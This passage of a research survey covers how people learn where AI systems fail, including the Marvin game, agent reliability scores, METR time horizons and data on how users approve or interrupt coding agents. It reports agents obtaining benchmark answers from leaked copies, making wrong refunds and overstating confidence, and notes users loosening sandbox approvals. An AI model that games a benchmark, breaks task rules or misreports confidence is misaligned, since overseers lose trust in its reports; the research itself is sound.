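Two properties of a boundary affect how easily people learn it. The first is simplicity, which Bansal and colleagues call parsimony. A boundary is simpler if it can be described more briefly. Suppose a system predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. If it is wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure, one combination of two features describes all its errors. If it is also wrong about old patients with high blood pressure, describing its errors takes two combinations, so the boundary is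 less simple.

Randomness, or stochasticity, is how far the system's errors depart from the description of the boundary. A boundary has no randomness if the system is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. If the system is right about one in ten of those young patients, a doctor can still use the description to decide which predictions to doubt, but not to tell exactly which ones are wrong.

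How random a boundary seems depends partly on what the user can see. Cases that look identical to a person may differ in ways that affect the system, so it seems to succeed and fail for no reason. This is why agent A in the earlier example could seem random to its user, although it failed the same ten tasks on every run. Some randomness would remain even if the user had all the information available to the system, because outcomes such as a patient's return to hospital depend partly on things that nobody recorded.

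### Learning by losing money

Bansal and colleagues tested both properties with a game about an assembly line. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes came down the line, and an AI system named Marvin judged whether each one was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The experimenters chose the defective objects at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

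One player made several mistakes before learning that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, the player began rejecting Marvin's answers on small red circles but kept accepting them on small blue ones, and lost money on several before rejecting those too. The player started treating all small circles alike only after accepting another wrong answer about a small red one, and made no mistakes after that. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

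This player at first drew the boundary too narrowly. People can also draw it too widely, for example by rejecting Marvin's answer on every small object when Marvin errs only on small circles. Outside the game, a boundary that is too wide may last longer, because a user who does all the doubtful tasks by hand never sees the agent succeed at them.

On average, players' earnings moved closer to the maximum possible as the game went on. Players earned more when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when it took two, and less when the objects had more visible features. When the number of visible features stayed the same, they earned more if the combination was more specific. These differences may partly reflect how often Marvin was wrong, because a second combination adds errors and a more specific one removes some, unless the experimenters adjust the mix of objects to compensate.

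### Errors on both sides of the boundary

Bansal and colleagues tested randomness by varying how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the description and about objects that did not. They hired 25 players for each condition. The third column of the table is illustrative and assumes that a quarter of all objects fitted the description.

| Error rate on objects that fit | Error rate on other objects | Overall error rate if a quarter fit | Players' correct decisions |
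|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25.0% | Rose during the game |
| 85% | 0% | 21.3% | Rose during the game |
| 70% | 0% | 17.5% | Rose during the game |
| 85% | 15% | 32.5% | Stayed near 50% |

When Marvin was wrong only about objects that fitted the description, the share of players making the correct decision rose towards 100%, although more randomness made learning harder. The 70% condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players accepted its answer. When Marvin also made errors on other objects, the share hardly improved and stayed near 50%, as it would if players chose between the two buttons at random. Someone who knew the boundary would have decided correctly at least 85% of the time, because Marvin followed it for 85% of the objects on each side.

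A small error rate outside the boundary can make the boundary much harder to learn because most objects are outside it. Among 100 objects, of which 25 fit the description, Marvin would be wrong about 21 that fit and 11 that don't. About a third of the failures a player saw would therefore involve objects that don't fit the description. In the other three conditions, every failure involved an object that did. This suggests that an AI agent's occasional failures on tasks it normally does well may hide the pattern more than its occasional successes on tasks it normally gets wrong.

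The experiment does not show that randomness alone made the difference. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different results, but they do not say that Marvin was equally accurate in these four conditions. If the mix of objects was the same throughout, Marvin was least accurate when it made errors on both sides of the boundary. Players also had less reason to learn that boundary, because someone who knew it would have gained an average of only one cent from each answer they accepted, compared with four cents when the boundary was clean. Cautious players may have pressed "compute" on almost everything, which would have counted as a wrong decision each time Marvin was right.

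Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the players to exclude people who weren't trying, which would leave about 19 in each condition. Some of those removed may have been trying but slow to learn, so the average person probably learns even a clean boundary less well than the results suggest. The exclusion makes the result for errors on both sides more striking, because even the better players hardly improved.

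### Allowing for a known error

People can also benefit from knowing how a system will be wrong, even if it is slightly wrong every time. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers too little by asking for more. This helps explain why constant errors did less damage to trust in the plant studies described earlier, including Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's 1996 study of an automatic pump.

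Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with 30 people in *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, and analysed the same experiment further in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021). In a game, participants had to shoot down missiles before they hit a row of cities. An automated agent aimed the gun, while the participant fired it and could take over aiming at any time. They played three 90-second rounds with each agent.

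All the agents except one perfect one had some random error in their aim. The predictable agents also aimed off in the same direction every time, such as above and to the right of the target. In simulations without a human player, the predictable and unpredictable agents did about equally well, hitting roughly 70% of missiles in the reliable pair and 30% in the unreliable pair. (One passage in both papers swaps the two pairs, but the results leave little doubt about which was which.)

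| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the participant spent aiming | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Reliable but unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable but predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable and unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | n/a |

When the agent was reliable, people spent half as much time correcting the aim if it was also predictable, and they still destroyed more missiles. They also trusted the predictable agent more and found the game less demanding. With the unreliable agents, predictability reduced the workload slightly but made no difference to trust. Trust in both unreliable agents was already close to the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability could not lower it much further. Neither unreliable agent helped people do better than they did alone.

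Reliability mattered more than predictability in this game. Compared with an unreliable agent, a reliable one raised the share of missiles destroyed by 14 percentage points when both were unpredictable and by 22 points when both were predictable. Predictability helped mainly when the agent was reliable, adding 10 points for reliable agents and 2 for unreliable ones.

Participants in the missile game knew the direction of the agent's errors, but players in the assembly-line game had to learn which answers were wrong. A user who knows that an AI agent always writes dates in the American order can convert them all without looking for mistakes. A user who knows that an agent misreads only handwritten invoices still has to read those but can skip the printed ones.

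The type of error can matter even when an agent's overall performance stays the same. In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2020) gave 24 people agents that performed similarly but made slips (less accurate work), lapses (things left undone) or mistakes (wrong priorities). Slips and mistakes harmed performance more than lapses did, and slips reduced reliance more than mistakes did. A lapse may be easier to repair because the person can see what is missing and do it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), which examines how mental models affect the performance of people working with AI, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

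### Knowing in advance

As an agent becomes more reliable, users have less chance of learning from experience where it still fails, because they see fewer failures. The player who learned about small circles accepted at least five wrong answers first. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks would take 1,000 tasks on average to produce five failures, and a user who noticed only half of its failures would need 2,000 tasks to notice five. By then, an update might have changed where the agent fails.

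Instructions can give people some of this knowledge before they see a failure. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2021), Vanessa Bowden and colleagues had people do a simulated air traffic control task with automation that missed one conflict between aircraft. The instructions led participants to expect either constant reliability or reliability that rose and fell. Participants caught the failure more often if they expected reliability to be low at that point than if they expected it to be high.

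This result bears on the single-failure experiments described earlier. Bowden's participants had no earlier failures to learn from, yet having a rough idea of when to be careful made a difference. The comparison does not show how much of that difference came from extra care when people expected trouble and how much from carelessness when they did not. A warning that points to the wrong time or type of task could therefore make a failure easier to miss.

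In 2008, Xiaocong Fan and colleagues studied people assessing threats in a simulated military task with agents that made systematic errors. According to Daronnat and colleagues, the study found that people who knew about an agent's errors adjusted their trust accordingly and did the task better, but too much information about the errors quickly overloaded them. A short description of a simple boundary between where an agent works and where it fails is therefore likely to be more useful than a long list of past failures.

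### Expecting one general ability

People start with expectations about where an AI system will fail, and these can persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then learned the true scores. The experimenters had matched the AI and human partners topic by topic, so they had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

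Participants who never saw the true scores thought an AI partner would beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner would beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected a partner that scored well in one topic to score well in the others, and they expected this much more strongly of AI partners than of human ones, though they did notice some differences between topics. The less accurate AI partners did worse overall than participants first expected, and after the first round participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics. This made their estimates worse in mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating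 these partners. After four rounds, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

Some caution about separating the topics was reasonable, because participants saw only four scores per topic, and the score of a partner who gets half the questions right varies by chance alone by about 1.7 questions from set to set. But chance affected human partners' scores just as much, and participants separated the topics better when the partner was human.

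The "AI system" in this experiment combined different language models, chosen so that its scores in each topic matched a person's. A single real system might have more closely related abilities, or a stranger mix of strengths. Users may also have different expectations now, because the experiment took place in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

Users who assume an agent is about equally good at everything will be slow to learn which types of task it fails at. If it mishandles a spreadsheet, they may trust it less with emails, which it writes well. If it then writes a series of good emails, they may trust it again with spreadsheets. Lee and See call this low functional specificity of trust. Participants in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues may also have judged the tool as a whole, since they bid about as much after errors on easy diagrams as after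 errors on hard ones.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Distrust spread less widely in Muir and Moray's plant, where operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted its other functions less, but did not come to distrust independent components. Those operators could see which parts of the plant were separate. The user of an AI agent usually deals with a single chat window, whichever models and tools are behind it, so they may find it harder to tell which part has failed.

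### Plausible stories about how a system works

People also try to work out why a system behaves as it does, and a mistaken explanation can lead them to expect failures in the wrong places. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a US military research programme on explaining AI systems. The researchers recruited people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and paired them with an AI helper that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. Players could choose when to use the helper, so they had good reason to learn when it helped and when it did harm.

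Druce and colleagues found no evidence that players understood the helper significantly better, or got significantly better results with it, until they saw explanations of its behaviour. They describe the players' ideas about the AI as "fantastically wrong" and often hard to change. The players had firm expectations of how a game AI behaves from many hours of playing against computer opponents in commercial games. Experience with one system can therefore make it harder to learn where another fails.

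People can also misunderstand why a system performs well. Druce and colleagues trained another agent to play Amidar, a 1980s game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. But when the researchers removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule about enemies. Someone who thought it was avoiding enemies would have expected it to do well without them, but it did badly. That agent was much simpler than current AI agents, but people can make the same mistake with a current agent if they assume it succeeds for the reasons a person would.

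An accurate account of how a system works doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants each used one to write a cover letter. When asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The experimenters planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

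People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but they left more errors relative to the letters' length, a medium difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word they wrote. The two groups' letters were about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. They also consider that these participants may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to spelling. Some may have cared more about finishing a decent letter in 20 minutes than about polishing it.

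The evidence that the explanation made people careless is fairly weak. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the experimenters did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, although this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of language background on accepted errors. A pilot study with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others.

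The videos also taught people how the assistant worked rather than where it failed. The program chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so understanding language models could not have helped participants predict which ones to distrust. They had to read each suggestion carefully. All of them noticed that the assistant made errors, but some still left errors in.

### Updates that move the boundary

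A user's correct knowledge of where a system fails can become outdated when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make wrong decisions about these patients because she still expects the system to be right about them.

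They tested such changes in the assembly-line game. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds, and an update then raised its accuracy to 85% for the remaining 75. For some players, the boundary stayed the same. For others, it narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update removed errors without adding any. For a third group, the update moved the boundary and introduced new errors.

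Players whose AI received an update that added no new errors scored higher than players who had no update. Players whose update introduced new errors scored lower than those with no update, even though their AI was more accurate. Their performance fell after the update, then stabilized as they learned where the AI now failed. The loss therefore came from relearning, and the better accuracy might have made up for it over more rounds. Frequent updates would leave users less time to recover each loss.

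To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 of 100 objects before an update and 15 after it. If all 15 were among the original 20, *C* is 1. If all 15 are new errors, the new version is right about 65 of the 80 objects that the old version got right, and *C* is about 0.81. A player who kept to the old boundary would then accept 15 wrong answers and reject 20 right ones. Their earnings on the 100 objects would drop from $3.20 to $0.20, because all the new errors fall on answers they had learned to accept.

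Ordinary training can produce much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The extra data improved accuracy at predicting deaths in hospital, repeat offending and unpaid loans, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a system for predicting deaths, which after retraining was wrong on 60% of the cases its earlier version had got right.

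Developers can reduce this problem by penalising new errors during training. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong a system's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*

*D* measures how wrong the new version is on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much weight those cases receive. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably.

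## How consistent and predictable AI agents' failures are

In the assembly-line game, players hardly improved when Marvin made errors on both sides of its boundary. Users of an AI agent would have the same difficulty if it failed at random. They can learn more from its past failures if it fails at the same tasks each time, and if they can recognise those tasks by length, type or the agent's confidence.

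### Why an agent can fail at a task it has done before

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. An agent given the same request twice may therefore start by searching the web on one run and by opening a file on the next.

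At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, but the results can still vary. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting for every model that allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to how data centres do arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the program picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that choice.

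The tools and websites an agent uses also change. A page that loaded yesterday may time out today, or a flight database may start listing the airline before the departure time. An agent that expects the departure time to come first will then read the wrong field. The user, who made the same request as before, may see no reason for the failure.

Users also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that books the right flight when one user asks to leave on "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when a coworker writes "Friday AM".

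A small error rate matters more when a task has many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and one wrong step ruins the task, the agent will complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. If it runs the same task twice, one run will succeed and the other fail 17% of the time at ten steps, 48% at 50 and 23% at 200. Results vary most on medium-length tasks because the agent usually completes the short ones and usually fails the long ones. Real agents can do better than this if they notice and repair their errors, or worse if one error makes the next more likely.

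### Four measures besides the success rate

Rabanser and colleagues took their measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers judge a system by more than its average performance. The researchers call an agent's success rate its accuracy and use "reliability" for four other properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

The main measure of consistency is the outcome consistency score from the earlier example of agents A and B. For *T* tasks, each with its own success rate *p*, it is:

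*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

Agent A failed the same tasks on every run, and agent B failed at random. If both succeeded 80% of the time instead of 90%, agent A would still score 1, but agent B's score would fall from 0.64 to (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Agent A would complete 80% of the tasks eight times in a row. Agent B would have a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of completing any given task eight times in a row, but would almost certainly complete it at least once in eight attempts. A test that counts only an agent's best attempt would therefore rate agent B far above agent A.

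Measured scores tend to be too high because researchers can run each task only a few times. With five runs per task, as in this study, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. By luck, it would succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks, and those tasks would look perfectly consistent.

The first version of the study, by contrast, understated consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a statistical error gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for the first version, so that range is out of date.

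Two further measures of consistency concern how the agent works. Trajectory consistency compares the kinds of actions an agent takes on different runs, then the order in which it takes them. Resource consistency measures how much the agent's use of resources on a task varies from run to run.

Robustness is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and the names of tools' settings, and had a language model reword each request in five ways.

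Predictability depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how likely its answer was to be right. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, so an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 100% scores 0.80. The discrimination score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random ratings would score about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared error of the ratings.

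The researchers define safety narrowly, as the chance that the agent breaks a rule, such as by refunding more than a customer paid, multiplied by the severity of the violation. They leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three properties, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model ran as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the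 others contained errors. Each task therefore accounts for almost four percentage points of the success rate.

Princeton publishes the scores on its tracker. The table shows four of the 15 agents.

| Measure | Highest overall score | Most accurate | Least consistent outcomes | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.6% | 80.0% | 50.3% | 16.7% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
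| Consistent order of actions | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Consistent cost | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Overall reliability score | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent has one of the higher scores for outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time. The score alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful an agent is.

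Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low and that agents often fail at tasks they are able to do. But the scores also show that most failures of the best agents are not random. When the agent with the highest overall score fails a task, it has about a 21% chance of succeeding on a second attempt. This is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a given task, divided by its failure rate of 25.4%. The average is (1 − 0.83)/4, or about 0.043, which rises to 0.053 after correcting for the small number of runs. For the four most accurate agents, the chance of succeeding on a second attempt ranges from 19% to 28%. If every task were equally likely to fail, it would be 75% to 80%.

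These agents are therefore more like the one that always fails the same tasks than the one that fails at random. Trying again would fix only about a quarter of their failures. By the same calculation, 5% to 8% of their successes would turn into failures if they repeated the task. Someone who tests an agent once on a weekly job and then leaves it to run could expect a failure within a few months, even if the job stays the same.

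The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. This is partly because the lowest possible score depends on how often an agent succeeds. The minimum is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and about 0.96 for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

More accurate agents are not always more consistent in how they work. The most accurate agent scored 0.63 for taking its actions in the same order, while an agent that succeeded only 27.6% of the time scored 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Agents generally took similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. This makes their work harder to audit, because a reviewer who has learned what a good run looks like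 will see the steps in a different order next time.

Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The newest models made small reliability gains on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Consistency may be easier on τ-bench because agents have a limited set of actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

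Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats but less well with reworded requests. Across the 15 agents, the scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The most accurate agent scored 0.90, equivalent to its success rate falling from 80% to 72%. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. A slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run an entirely different search, while most wordings of a τ-bench request still lead to the same few valid actions.

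Safety improved more clearly. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, and the most accurate broke none in 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the airline tasks. However, a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

The tests may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use, where a higher temperature can add variation. The researchers also used only one program to run the agents on each set of tasks, and another might have produced different results. An audit found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA, including from websites that hosted copies of them. The researchers blocked these for the final version, but scores from the earlier version may be too high. Newer models than those tested are now in use.

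### Task length and type

Knowing how long a new task would take a person may help a user predict whether an agent will fail at it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds an 80% horizon, for tasks that a model should complete four times out of five.

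According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. Such a curve has the form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task.

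Like a plain success rate, this curve cannot show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time.

The time a task takes a person also predicts agent failure better over some ranges than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Knowing that one task takes a person five minutes and another takes 25 therefore does little to help predict which one an agent is more likely to fail, while knowing that one takes 30 minutes and another takes five hours helps much more.

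In real work, agents' success rates vary modestly with task length and more with task type. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they perform unevenly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. By task type, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

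The discrimination score makes these cues comparable. A user who trusted an agent more on shorter tasks would have a discrimination score of about 0.56 if the agent did equal numbers of tasks in the two length bands. A user who trusted it more on monitoring would have a score of about 0.77 if it did equal numbers of the two types of task. This comparison favours type, because the two length bands are adjacent, while the two types have very different success rates. Length would be a more useful cue if the user were comparing five-minute tasks with five-day ones.

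The success rates also change quickly. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. By October, they completed more than 23% of the longer tasks, so a user who had learned in March which task lengths to avoid would have been too cautious by then. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. If so, the increase suggests that people can learn something about where agents fail.

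Benchmarks may overstate how long a task an agent can handle at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates that convert models' general benchmark scores into METR's time horizons. At 80% success, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. The two are not fully comparable, because OpenAI counts only tasks completed without human intervention as successes, and a person may step in to save time or change the goal. Even so, a user who relied on a benchmark to decide which tasks to leave unchecked could be far too optimistic.

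The gap may exist partly because benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Users may therefore predict failures better from whether a task has a checkable answer than from its length.

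Longer tasks do not necessarily make an agent's errors more random. GAIA offers indirect evidence, because its harder questions need more steps and tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easy questions to the hard ones, depending on the model. They had thought outcomes might vary most on questions of medium difficulty, as in the example of an agent whose steps each succeed 99% of the time. Random failures could produce either trend. If a model's success rate falls from 95% to 60%, its outcomes become less consistent, but if it falls from 50% to 10%, they become more consistent because the model now fails nearly every time.

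Cost became less predictable on harder questions for most models. Gemini models and many Claude models also took many more actions on them. So an agent may fail a hard task as consistently as an easy one, but take a different route on each attempt and cost more to run.

### How well agents judge their own work

An agent's own confidence could be a better cue to failure than the task's length or type, because it can reflect what happened during the run, such as an error message, two sources that disagreed or a skipped step. But although the agents in the Princeton study have become better at estimating how often they succeed, they have not become reliably better at identifying which tasks they failed.

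Calibration has improved most clearly, especially in Claude models. The least accurate agent succeeded on only 17% of tasks and its confidence was wrong by an average of 64 percentage points, so it must have been greatly overconfident. For the agent with the highest overall score, the average error was 7 points.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's simulated customers may help, because their replies can alert the agent to a mistake, whereas a web page does not react to a wrong answer.

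The most accurate agent was a poor judge of its own work, with a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. Its calibration score was 0.80 and its Brier score 0.81, about what it would have got by always reporting complete confidence. Always reporting 80% would have given it a better Brier score, 0.84. Of the four most accurate agents, only the one with the highest overall score got a better Brier score than it would have by always reporting its average success rate.

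A difference in discrimination can matter a great deal to someone who has time to check only some of an agent's work. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks, and its user checks the 20% of results with the lowest confidence ratings. If the ratings for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the user would find about 23% of the failures with a discrimination score of 0.54, hardly more than the 20% they would find by checking at random. With a score of 0.75, they would find about 45% but still miss more than half.

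Errors in the tests can make agents look worse calibrated than they are. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks noticeably improved measured calibration, because some agents had been confident in correct answers that the answer key marked as wrong.

Researchers can measure an agent's confidence by asking the agent, using the probabilities the model gives to each token, or having a second model judge the work. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the agent because companies seldom show users those probabilities, and a second model adds cost and delay. They asked for the rating only after the agent had finished, so even a perfect rating would come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

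## How people supervise AI agents in practice

An agent's confidence only weakly predicts when it will fail, so users still have to catch most failures. Companies can record what users approve and when they interrupt, but these records do not show how closely users were paying attention. Experiments that plant errors can test whether people notice them, but they usually involve small groups and agents that fail often.

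### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covered people who began using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

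Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change explains part of the rise in interruptions, because a user who dislikes a command can refuse it if the agent asks first but has to interrupt if it doesn't. The total number of corrections may therefore have stayed the same or fallen.

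The experienced users were also unusual. The study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before. Those who stayed may have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default setting they disliked, rather than from growing trust.

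Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

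OpenAI has published less about how habits change with experience, but its programming agent, Codex, puts users under similar pressure. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and by default needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 and refused seven. If its decisions were correct, a person who approved all 720 actions without reading them would have been right 99% of the time.

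Some users avoid approval requests by switching off the restrictions or writing rules that approve whole classes of command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions, collected from open-source programmers willing to publish their logs. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure.

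The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Two possible reasons are that programmers who publish their logs work differently from other users and that the two studies counted questions differently.

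### Complacency or a change of method

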